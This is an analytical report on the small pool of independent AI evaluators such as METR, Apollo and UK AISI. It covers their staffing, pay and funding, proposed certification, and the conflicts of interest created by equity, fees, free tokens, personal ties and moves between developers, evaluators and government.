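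CNBC describes METR, Apollo and Transluce as part of a "handful of small third-party groups". Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack alongside METR, is another nonprofit in the field. If Apollo, Redwood and Transluce each had as many technical staff as METR, which is probably an overestimate, the four would have 100 technical staff in total, fewer people than OpenAI's British subsidiary alone employed in 2025.

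### Governments and universities

UK AISI said it had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, which made it larger than METR is now. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, had about 125 staff that year, but many were lawyers, economists and administrators. CAISI must have fewer than 184 staff, since IFP has recommended an increase to that number, but no exact figure is available. UK AISI and CAISI have mainly tested capabilities other than research automation, so many of their staff have never worked on it.

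| Organisation | Figure | What it counts | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4,500 in March 2026 | All employees | Unnamed sources; Reuters could not confirm it |
| Frontier developers together | Over 1,300 | Signatories of the July letter | A minimum for staff, with an unknown share of researchers |
| METR | 25 | Named technical staff | METR's own list; includes engineers |
| Apollo Research | 6 | The team going to OpenAI | Apollo's own announcement; leaves out its other staff |
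| UK AISI | Over 100 | Technical staff in 2025 | Its own figure, now old |
| EU AI Office | About 125 | All staff in 2025 | Its own figure, now old |
| CAISI | Under 184 | All staff | An inference from IFP's proposal |

Qualified people at universities are the hardest to count. Universities employ many statisticians, economists and survey researchers who could do much of what METR did with benchmark scores, headcounts and questionnaires. Hardly any of them have recently trained a large model, and the professors who have done so usually did it at a company.

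Together, these figures give an estimate of a few hundred technical people who test AI models outside the companies that develop them, perhaps a few dozen of whom know research automation well. The smaller number is little better than a guess. Neither number excludes people whose shares, family links or past jobs compromise their independence, so the pool of independent experts will be smaller still.

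### Why the skill gathers in companies

No university has the computing power for a full-sized training run, so anyone who wants experience of one has to work for a company that does.

Academics could once learn a good deal about frontier training from papers that AI companies published. Fist and colleagues point out that in 2020 OpenAI published detailed information on GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data, and that in 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which show how a model's capabilities depend on its size, data and training compute. They want the companies to "return to the historical norms", which implies that the companies no longer publish such detail. Outsiders' knowledge of the methods therefore gets more out of date each year, however hard they study.

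Most newly trained people also go to companies. In 2022 about 71% of new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry and 20% in academia, according to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report. In 2011 the shares were about 41% each. "Industry" here means any company, so the figures don't show how many graduates joined frontier developers.

The developers also pay far more than anyone else. OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million (roughly $3 million) each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). The figure comes from the company's accounts, so it is more reliable than most press figures on AI pay. But it is an average cost, mostly salaries and share awards, and a few very large awards could pull it well above what a typical researcher gets.

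METR (2026) advertises base salaries of $285,548 to $503,116 for technical staff, the source of the press figure of "up to $503,000", and adds that it may pay "very experienced and exceptional researchers" much more. An older, undated METR advertisement offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. The bottom of the range has since risen by about 80% and the top by almost 40%, so METR has been trying to keep up. Its *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those at the top AI companies. That may be accurate, but those companies can also offer shares, which METR cannot do as a nonprofit.

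Government pay is lower still. The main US civil service pay scale topped out at about $195,000 in 2025, some $90,000 below the bottom of METR's range. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing IVOs might be better off outside government, partly to avoid such pay caps. Assistant professors of computer science in the United States usually earn well under $200,000 for the nine-month academic year, though some also consult, possibly for the companies they might later have to judge.

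### Whether people or money are scarcer

Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, told Business Insider that METR had raised substantial funding but was short of talent and had trouble hiring enough researchers. According to Business Standard, METR has since secured commitments of around $71 million over six months.

METR's accounts support her. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to a tax filing cited by CNBC. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked donors for about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work, or about $15 million in all. METR has raised $71 million, nearly five times that. This would pay 25 technical staff for more than five years at $503,116 a year each, the top of the advertised range, before benefits and computing costs.

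Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, disagrees. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," he told CNBC. He thinks the whole sector needs a viable business model and people willing to pay for evaluations year after year. Anthropic concedes that independent evaluation has no settled funding system and thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the ecosystem is "not robust enough right now".

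They may be talking about different things. The commitments to METR are large, but they are gifts made in a year when evaluators were suddenly in the news. A researcher with a family and a mortgage may reasonably wonder whether donors will still be interested in five years. Smaller evaluators without METR's reputation have more cause to worry.

OpenAI's average cost per employee in Britain is about $3 million, and at that rate $71 million would employ METR's 25 technical staff for roughly one year. METR can easily pay the salaries it advertises but has nowhere near enough money to match what developers pay. In an undated post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes called the growth of her team the central constraint on METR's work, but added that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering". The post also describes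 METR as open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, which METR now refuses, so the post predates the current policy and perhaps the $71 million too.

The shortage exists partly because evaluators can't match the salaries developers pay. More funding for METR would not fully solve it, because some researchers want to build models, and no evaluator can offer them that.

Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. An evaluator with capital can evidently hire quickly. But Vals tests how well models perform tasks in particular industries, and it can recruit for that from a much larger group of people than METR can. METR asks applicants to know the patterns of successful and unsuccessful work in frontier machine-learning research.

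The shortage limits METR's output. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes Barnes calling METR and similar organisations "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. She listed benchmarks that METR could not build fast enough, safety claims it had no time to answer, and company and government requests for assessments that it could not meet. METR acknowledges in an advertisement for staff to run its tests, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, that it does not yet run evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed that a formal role in regulation would demand.

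### How quickly the skill goes stale

Former employees of AI developers seem like good recruits because they have done the work and no longer report to the company, but their usefulness depends on how long ago they left. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, for instance by giving the same technical questions to people who left one, two and three years ago. The evidence is indirect, and much of it concerns measurement methods.

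METR's own methods go out of date quickly. In its controlled trial, early-2025 AI models slowed experienced open-source developers down. In a follow-up, newer models sped developers up, but METR concluded that the trial design had become unreliable. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, explains why. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to help with, because they did not want to work without it. Others ran several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task was no longer a useful measure. An evaluator who had mastered the 2025 design would have had to learn a new one.

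METR's best-known test did no better. It measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task the system can complete on its own, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR released a larger set of tasks in January 2026, but it was nearly saturated by the time of the same progress report. In its advertisement, METR expects to be running the next version on models within 6 to 18 months.

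Knowledge of training methods probably ages at a similar rate. Barnes writes that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model, and that METR therefore needs staff who might otherwise work for a developer. A researcher who left a developer in early 2024, before the switch to reasoning models, would know the theory behind them but would not have seen first-hand how much such a switch can raise benchmark scores.

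If METR's central estimate is right, progress is now twice as fast as it was, so a researcher who spends one year away from a developer misses as much as they once would have in two. This may overstate the loss, since scores can rise without a change of method, for example when a company trains the same kind of model for longer, but a faster pace is unlikely to make old knowledge last longer.

Skill in statistics, survey design and looking for other explanations of a trend goes out of date more slowly. One of the most serious objections to METR's estimate came from nostalgebraist, who used public scores. A fair guess is that detailed knowledge of a company's training methods loses much of its value within 12 to 18 months, while general judgement about machine-learning research lasts several years. If so, a former employee is most useful as a judge in the first year after leaving, when outsiders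 also have most reason to doubt her independence.

Placing evaluators inside AI companies is one way to work around the shortage. METR's six researchers at Anthropic are learning current methods and can use what they learn in their next assessment, as far as confidentiality allows.

### Ways to enlarge the pool

Fellowships are the usual way into the field. MATS, a programme based in Berkeley, pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for about three months, and some developers run their own fellowships. Graduates still need a year or two in an evaluator's team before they can lead part of an assessment. People who start in 2027 would therefore reach that point in 2028 or 2029, and they would still lack experience of full-sized training runs unless they had spent time inside a developer. Most of the work of training them falls on senior staff, who are in the shortest supply.

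Hiring experts from neighbouring fields is quicker. An economist who knows how to estimate productivity, or a statistician used to small samples, could contribute within months. METR's hiring process can include a coding screen, take-home work tests, interviews and a trial of about two days in the office, so selection need not take long. These recruits would still need a colleague with frontier experience to tell them whether two training runs are comparable.

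Kalkar and colleagues propose a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential, modelled on a qualification in AI governance from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Candidates would take proficiency tests to show that they can design an evaluation, apply a method, interpret the results, and recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion. The idea for these tests comes from forensic science, where laboratories test their analysts in this way. Testers could also add simulated cases to evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which cases were tests. Evaluators would have to renew the credential periodically, and Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a privacy credential that people renew every two years. An organisation's status as an IVO would depend on its staff holding up-to-date certificates.

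Forensic testing works because the tester knows the right answer, such as whether two fingerprints sent to a laboratory came from the same finger. Nobody knows how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic, so an examiner cannot mark an estimate right or wrong. An examiner could instead make up data for an imaginary company with a known speedup, then check whether candidates recover it and report a sensible margin of error. This would expose poor statistics but would not show whether a candidate can tell that a real company has changed its training method. Kalkar and colleagues warn that showing an evaluator can apply a method properly does not show that the method supports the conclusion.

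Renewing certificates every two years also looks too infrequent for this subject. If progress runs at double speed, two years bring as much of it as four did before. A certificate issued in early 2024 would not have come up for renewal until after reasoning models had changed the field.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, neither the criteria for certifying AI evaluators nor the institutions to do it exist yet. Someone has to write the criteria, build the tests and accredit the certifying body before anyone can take an exam. Two to three years seems realistic for this, which would mean the first certificates in about 2029. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028, so the first auditors will probably start without them. Kalkar and colleagues expect something like this and recommend that the body designating IVOs, which need not be part of a government, start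 with what it can already check, such as applicants' technical expertise and how they document their work. Certification would mostly identify people who are already competent. It would increase their number only if the prospect of a recognised profession attracted people who would otherwise do other work.

IFP's proposal for CAISI is the largest. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and they think planning and managing a response to automated research would probably cost much more. An earlier IFP proposal with the same budget included a staff of 184. CAISI would also place staff inside the developers so that the government could see their main research projects and how they manage risk. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, has suggested a budget of $50 to $100 million.

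The $84 million comes to about $457,000 for each of the 184 people. That has to cover computing, contracts and offices as well as pay, and the federal pay scale would still apply unless Congress allowed exceptions. Even if Congress approved the money quickly, recruiting and vetting that many people would probably take two years, and those placed inside a developer would need some months there before they could judge the work. METR's team already knew the subject and still needed eleven weeks for its assessment. Having a working CAISI team for research automation before 2029 would be a good result.

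The 184 would be more than seven times METR's current technical staff. If CAISI recruited from METR, Apollo and UK AISI, the government would gain expertise while the country would have about as many independent judges as before. Recruiting from the developers would add to their number, but the recruits would have to take a very large pay cut.

The quickest measure Fist and colleagues propose requires no one to be trained. Developers would voluntarily publish information about trends in research automation and the science behind their models, so that outside experts could analyse it. They argue that this would do the leading companies little harm, since they probably know most of it about each other already. If a company published its compute, its headcount and the scores of its internal models, a good statistician could start analysing the figures the same week, though publication would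 not give a professor the skills of a training engineer.

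## Equity, pay and personal links

Few people learn to judge AI research automation without working for a frontier developer, and developers pay their researchers partly in shares. Anyone choosing judges from the few dozen qualified outsiders therefore has to ask what each of them owns, who else pays them, and whom they live and socialise with. Some of these ties give a judge a reason to avoid finding that a threshold has been crossed, while others give a reason to favour that finding.

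### Shares and options

Staff at a private company may receive shares or options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. An option has value only if the share price can rise above that price. Both kinds of award usually vest over about four years, meaning that staff earn them in instalments. Someone who resigns after two years keeps the vested half, although she may have only a few months to use any options. A researcher who left in 2024 may have had no salary from the company or access to it since then and still have most of her wealth in it.

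Vested shares in a private company are hard to get rid of. They have no public market, and the company's rules usually forbid transferring them without its consent. Holders wait for the company to organise a sale, for example by offering to buy back the shares. Anthropic ran a buyback in 2025 for current and former staff with at least two years' service, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. They could sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person, at a price that valued the company at $61.5 billion. Someone with $30 million in shares could therefore have sold less than 7% of them. A former employee who wanted to give up her whole stake to serve as a judge had no way to do so.

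Barnes met the same difficulty at OpenAI, where she worked before founding METR. She sold all her OpenAI equity to minimise any real or apparent conflict with METR's work, and would have sold sooner if the company had offered more chances. OpenAI did not let her donate the shares, put them in a charitable fund or give them to a colleague. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of the equity, which was the closest she could come to selling at the time. Such a pledge cuts the holder's personal gain to a fifth, though she may still care how much her chosen charities receive.

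Selling shares early can also mean giving up large gains. At its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting staff options and share awards, which was about 24 times its valuation in the 2025 buyback. The share price rose by less than that because the company had issued new shares in between, but a researcher who sold $2 million of shares in the buyback still probably gave up tens of millions of dollars.

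Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, opening at $111.50 against an offer price of $83, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Most existing holders are under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell, that lasts up to 180 days, or until about the middle of May 2027. For the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company, the limit is 365 days. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

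Anthropic's listing gives former staff a way to sell their shares, but those who want to become judges would need to sell before seeing the company's unpublished figures, because trading on inside information is illegal. The lock-up may stop them from selling in time. OpenAI does not appear to have listed yet, so its former staff still have to wait for the company to arrange a sale.

### What a finding could cost a shareholder

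Suppose a former Anthropic researcher holds 50,000 shares, worth $4.15 million at the offer price, and sits on a panel that must decide whether the company has crossed its research threshold. The panel finds that it has, Anthropic postpones its next model, and the share price falls to 20% below the offer price. Her shares are then worth $830,000 less, a loss of more than one and a half times the highest annual salary METR advertises.

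| Shares held | Value at $83 | Loss if the price falls 5% | Loss if it falls 20% | Loss if it falls 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $415,000 | $20,750 | $83,000 | $166,000 |
| 50,000 | $4.15 million | $207,500 | $830,000 | $1.66 million |
| 500,000 | $41.5 million | $2.08 million | $8.3 million | $16.6 million |

Options make the loss proportionally larger. If she instead held 50,000 options to buy at $50, they would be worth $1.65 million at a share price of $83 and $820,000 at $66.40. The loss is again $830,000, but it is about half of the options' value.

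Her vote costs her money only if it changes the outcome. If voting for the finding raises its chance from 40% to 60%, the vote costs her a fifth of $830,000 on average, or $166,000. Tax would reduce all these amounts. Few people would knowingly change their verdict for that much money, but it is more likely to affect how hard she looks for other explanations. METR's estimate has a wide uncertainty range, so a judge who would rather not see a doubling has plenty of respectable reasons to doubt one.

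The 20% fall is an assumption, and the price could rise instead, because investors may read a finding that AI has doubled the pace of research as proof that the company is ahead. METR published its estimate on 5 November. Five days later Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 for its shares, and it then sold them for more than $78. Many things affect the share price of a company about to list, so this does not show that METR's estimate helped, but the estimate evidently did not deter buyers.

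Which way a shareholder is biased therefore depends on what a finding leads to. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at its Critical level, which gives a holder of OpenAI shares a reason to resist that finding. Anthropic's policy attaches no automatic pause to its research threshold, so a holder of Anthropic shares has less to fear. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on the day of the listing to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and not to bend to business pressure. If he means it, a finding is more likely to lead to a delay, and so to the loss in the example.

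### Fees, grants and free computing

A consulting fee does not change with the share price, but the hope of another contract biases a judge, nearly always in the client's favour. A contract that has ended creates less bias, but the consultant may later have to judge something he worked on. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to the safety document for its GPT-4o model. Hewitt later co-wrote a report for the evaluator Transluce that assessed GPT-4o. Nothing suggests that he shaded his conclusions, but a reader of the Transluce report would want to know about his earlier work for OpenAI.

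Organisations take fees too. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends payment in principle, arguing that evaluators should become a normal industry whose members are paid fairly. An evaluator with twenty paying clients could afford to lose one, but there are only a handful of frontier developers today, so each client matters a great deal.

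Research funding affects experts' judgment more slowly. A professor whose grant from a developer supports two doctoral students knows they will suffer if it is not renewed, and may choose safer questions or softer wording without noticing. Epoch AI, whose index METR took as its starting point, gets most of its money from grants and donations. But Epoch AI's *Support us* says that it also receives funding from large AI companies, including Google, and that it built a leading mathematics benchmark with OpenAI. A statistician who relies on Epoch AI's figures therefore has a slight, indirect tie to those companies, although anyone can check the published scores.

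Free computing is harder to classify. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of their free tokens, the units of text by which the companies charge for use of their models. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are these companies' main product, and that METR's would be worth many millions of dollars if it resold them, though he is sure it never would.

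An evaluator has to run a model to test it, and if it paid list price, donors' money would go to the company under test. Free tokens used for testing resemble an auditor's free access to a client's accounts. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, where they replace something it would otherwise have to buy. Those tokens are a gift, and their value grows as more of METR's work consists of directing AI agents.

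### Partners and friends

A spouse's salary and shares belong to the household, so they bias a judge in much the same way as her own. Her verdict may also affect her husband's career if his colleagues resent it. Friendship involves no money, and its effect is less predictable. A friend in sales may make a company's optimism sound reasonable, while a friend on a safety team may be privately alarmed. The developers' staff are divided, and many signed the July letter on pacing AI development. Friendship also affects whom a judge believes when two interviews conflict.

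Friendships are common in this field because so many of the people in it live near each other. METR disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also disclosed that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with auditing, where an accountant would normally count as conflicted if she had dated or lived with the people whose books she was checking, and where the same concern applies to the managers who control her career. That is a fair standard, but METR can't replace a conflicted evaluator with one of thousands of colleagues, as a large accounting firm can.

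### The dispute over METR

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have. Within days critics attacked METR's ties, citing where its staff had worked, a marriage, and its donors.

Past employment is easy to confirm. According to the Argentine news site El Destape, METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit run by Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. Barnes, who had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, came to lead the team, and it became a separate organisation in 2023. Its researchers include former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Former employees may feel loyalty to the company or hold a grudge against it, so past employment alone is weak evidence of which way they might be biased. Shares they kept would be stronger evidence, and Anthropic's *An update on independent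 evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold them.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic. Karnofsky used to run Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of AI safety work. According to Gyges, it funded the Alignment Research Center before METR split off from the center, and METR thanked Karnofsky in some of its early publications. The marriage therefore connects Anthropic to a former funder of METR's parent organisation but not to anyone who assessed Anthropic, and some hostile accounts do not make this clear.

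The claim about donors drew the most attention. Two days after Amodei's proposal, Kevin Bass, who writes a newsletter, alleged that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was using Anthropic shares to support METR through his foundation and Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* collected evidence related to the claim but did not check it. Forbes had reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes later put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, 0.8% would be worth more than $7 billion.

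Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the foundation and brought him "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. These replies answer the suggestion that Moskovitz is enriching himself, but not the weaker point that a charity has more to give away when its shares rise, and that the groups it might support know this.

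The money reached METR less directly than Bass's summary implies. METR's public list of supporters includes neither Moskovitz's foundation nor Coefficient Giving, although it mentions "many others". Gyges found that $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a programme at RAND, an American research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspects everyone knew where the money would end up but says he cannot prove it. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million METR raised, it is about a seventh of the total. For this funding to bias a review, METR's staff would have to believe that an unwelcome verdict on Anthropic would reach RAND's grant-makers or Coefficient Giving and lose METR its next grant. That's possible, but Coefficient Giving funds AI safety work because it worries about AI, so it might equally reward a harsh verdict.

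METR takes no compensation for risk assessments and has accepted no funding from AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* adds that it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Barnes had earlier set looser rules in *Quick takes*, which allowed such donations if, among other limits, the employees were not senior decision-makers and the gifts stayed below half of METR's funding. She acknowledged then that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it could not remove.

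The rules cover developers and their employees but not investors, so someone who owns a large stake in Anthropic and has never worked there can apparently give to METR. Barring investors would exclude many likely donors, since the people who care enough about AI to fund its evaluation often invested in it early. METR also receives money from pooled funds, which combine gifts from several donors, so it may not always know whose shares paid for a grant.

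METR's published verdicts are the best evidence that Anthropic has not captured it. METR criticized Anthropic's February report and, two weeks before the listing, its August report. An evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would have softened its criticism or published it later. But METR agreed both times that the overall risk was low, and nobody can know what reviewers with no friends at Anthropic would have concluded from the same private material. The verdicts are therefore strong evidence against a crude bias but only weak evidence against a subtle one.

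According to Bak-Coleman, one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the November assessment, which supports the critics' case. METR had disclosed the talks itself. Gyges suggests that METR could hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. That would cost little compared with $71 million, and it would at least replace the argument about who knows whom with a public list of connections.

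### A shared outlook

Experts can sell their shares in an AI company, cut personal ties with its staff and still share their views. METR writes that AI systems will probably at some point be able to do most of what humans can do, and that humanity could lose control of them. Anthropic's founders hold much the same view. According to El Destape, several of METR's main funders also have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many of its members see advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers.

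Critics of this shared outlook disagree about how it biases evaluators' judgements. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company spreads alarm to get rules that suit it. If he is right, an evaluator who shares the alarm helps the company by confirming that its products are as powerful as it claims. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence instead say that evaluators let companies carry on until someone proves a system dangerous, and test only for the dangers the companies already worry about.

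Both complaints could be partly right. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) concluded that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern and that the quarrel reflected a real philosophical divide. That answers the accusation of bad faith, but sincere people can be biased too. A judge who has spent ten years expecting AI to improve itself may accept weak evidence that it has started. She may also trust a company more because its leaders say they share her fears.

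Supporters of evaluators usually argue that people who think the danger is imaginary seldom spend years learning to measure it, so excluding everyone who takes it seriously would exclude nearly everyone competent. They add that critics should point to particular decisions instead of inferring bias from someone's associations. METR's team also found more acceleration than it had expected, which is evidence that evaluators' outlook does not dictate their results.

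The community is also less uniform than it seems from outside. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors "free from commercial or political influence". Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of the people designing audits work for organisations that might carry them out. But they also include university researchers and staff of two think tanks far from effective altruism, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Abundance Institute.

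An expert's outlook matters more when readers can't check the work. If a statistician publishes her data and her calculation, readers don't need to know what she believes about the future. But METR's estimate of AI's share of the speed-up rests largely on redacted evidence and the team's judgement, so readers have to trust METR's sense of what is plausible. A team with different expectations might have arrived at a different number.

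### Stakes in rivals and public commitments

Ties can also prejudice a judge against a developer. Goodfire is one of the assessors OpenAI took on in November. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the shares, it part-owns a firm examining its main rival, and a damaging report on OpenAI could win Anthropic customers. He adds that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Goodfire itself probably has an incentive to favor OpenAI, since it would like OpenAI to invite it back.

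Shares in large technology companies often give their owners conflicting financial interests. At the offer price, Google's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion, and its parent, Alphabet, also joined a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares alongside the listing. A former Google DeepMind researcher who kept her Alphabet shares therefore owns part of Anthropic's competitor and, indirectly, part of Anthropic. If a finding slowed Anthropic down, Google's own models might gain customers while its investment lost value. She would have trouble telling whether she would gain or lose overall, but an outsider would still see a conflict of interest.

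Ordinary savings could soon raise the same question. Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100, an index that many funds copy, after 15 trading days, or about 10 December. Suppose a professor has $500,000 in such a fund and Anthropic makes up 4% of it. She would indirectly own $20,000 of Anthropic, and a 20% fall in its share price would cost her $4,000. Few people would keep her off a panel over that sum, but a rule barring judges from holding any financial interest would exclude her unless it exempted funds.

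A public commitment can bias a judge who has no money at stake. A signatory of the July letter has asked the government to prepare for pacing AI development, and a finding of "crossed" would strengthen the case for that. Someone who has argued for years that regulation will make America lose its lead has a reason to want "not crossed". Forecasts create a similar pressure, because a researcher who has predicted in print that research will be fully automated by 2028, or that it won't be for decades, would have to admit an error if the evidence contradicted her. Cotra has already written that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, so she would have to publicly reverse her position to find otherwise.

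## Moves between developers, evaluators and government

Cotra joined METR after years at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky used to run, and several of her colleagues came from companies that METR assesses. People competent to judge a developer may well have worked there or may want to. Hoping for a job there gives them a reason to please the company. Past employment can leave them loyal to it, but also gives them the knowledge that makes their judgment useful.

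### From developers to evaluators

Beth Barnes evaluated models at an AI company before she did so from outside, at METR. According to her METR staff profile, *Beth Barnes*, she worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on scaling laws for forecasting progress, and at OpenAI she evaluated code models for misalignment before their release.

METR's staff list in late November 2026 included others who had made the same move. Joe Benton was the lead author of Anthropic's 2024 research on whether AI models could sabotage human decisions. Rif A. Saurous spent many years at Google. Tom Cunningham, an economist, came from OpenAI's economic research team. Wired reported in December 2025 that he had complained on leaving that the team was drifting from research towards advocacy. Many of METR's other staff came from doctoral programmes, fellowships or grant-makers.

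Miles Brundage made a similar move when he left OpenAI in October 2024, after more than six years there. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted to continue his work with fewer constraints, because the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish. He later founded a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers.

Some moves don't increase the number of independent experts. Ryan Greenblatt, who became known for his work at Redwood Research, now appears on METR's list, a change that strengthens METR's next assessment but weakens Redwood's.

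Developers also recruit from each other. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that the investment firm SignalFire found in May 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire thought some of this was to be expected, since Anthropic was the fashionable new company. Because of these moves, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at an evaluator probably has ties to Anthropic too, through former colleagues who went there.

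### From evaluators and government to developers

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a July 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. Korbak was then at UK AISI, a government tester, and had earlier worked at Anthropic. Balesni was at Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator. Both later left for OpenAI.

OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni around the start of October 2026, along with a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he was told on his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired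 OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any company intellectual property. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it remained committed to working with outside evaluators.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, staff who stayed may now hesitate to talk to evaluators. CNBC quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. This matters to evaluators who depend on interviews, because people who once worked at an evaluator are probably the most willing to explain things to one.

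The most prominent person to move out of a government tester is Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in June 2025. Under her, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to test their models. She left in February 2025. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, reported that by the end of May she was working at Anthropic, as was Tarun Chhabra, another former Biden official. Ben Buchanan, who had worked on AI in the Biden White House, was advising the company. Albergotti reports that Trump officials complained about these hires at a White House meeting, though mainly because they thought Anthropic opposed their policies. Nothing suggests that Kelly favoured Anthropic while in office, but an outsider can't rule out from the dates that she already had such a job in mind.

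Rishi Sunak set up the body that became UK AISI while he was British prime minister. In October 2025, fifteen months after leaving office, he took paid advisory roles with Anthropic and Microsoft.

Karnofsky's move is harder to classify. In 2024 METR's website listed him among its people, and his profile there, *Holden Karnofsky*, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He has since joined Anthropic. The link between METR and Anthropic was therefore closer than his marriage and his old job as a funder would suggest, although METR had disclosed it. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile piece in a conservative outlet, emphasises such links, including the fact that Christiano, whose centre METR grew out of, once shared a house with Dario Amodei, but it gives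 no example of a METR judgement that they changed.

### From developers and evaluators to government

Governments need testers who have seen how companies train models, so they recruit from companies. UK AISI hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI for senior posts. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, about three years after he had left OpenAI.

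Evaluators' staff also move into government work. MATS's *Michael Chen* describes how Chen went from METR to being a science advisor who coordinates with officials across California's state government on subjects including automated AI research. At METR he had advised leading developers on their catastrophic risk frameworks, so he may now have to comment on documents he helped to shape.

There seems to be no well-known case of a tester moving between the EU AI Office and a developer. The office buys some of its expertise under contract, without anyone changing jobs. METR, for example, has a technical assistance contract to help the office assess the risk of people losing control of AI.

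### Loyalty, hope and inside knowledge

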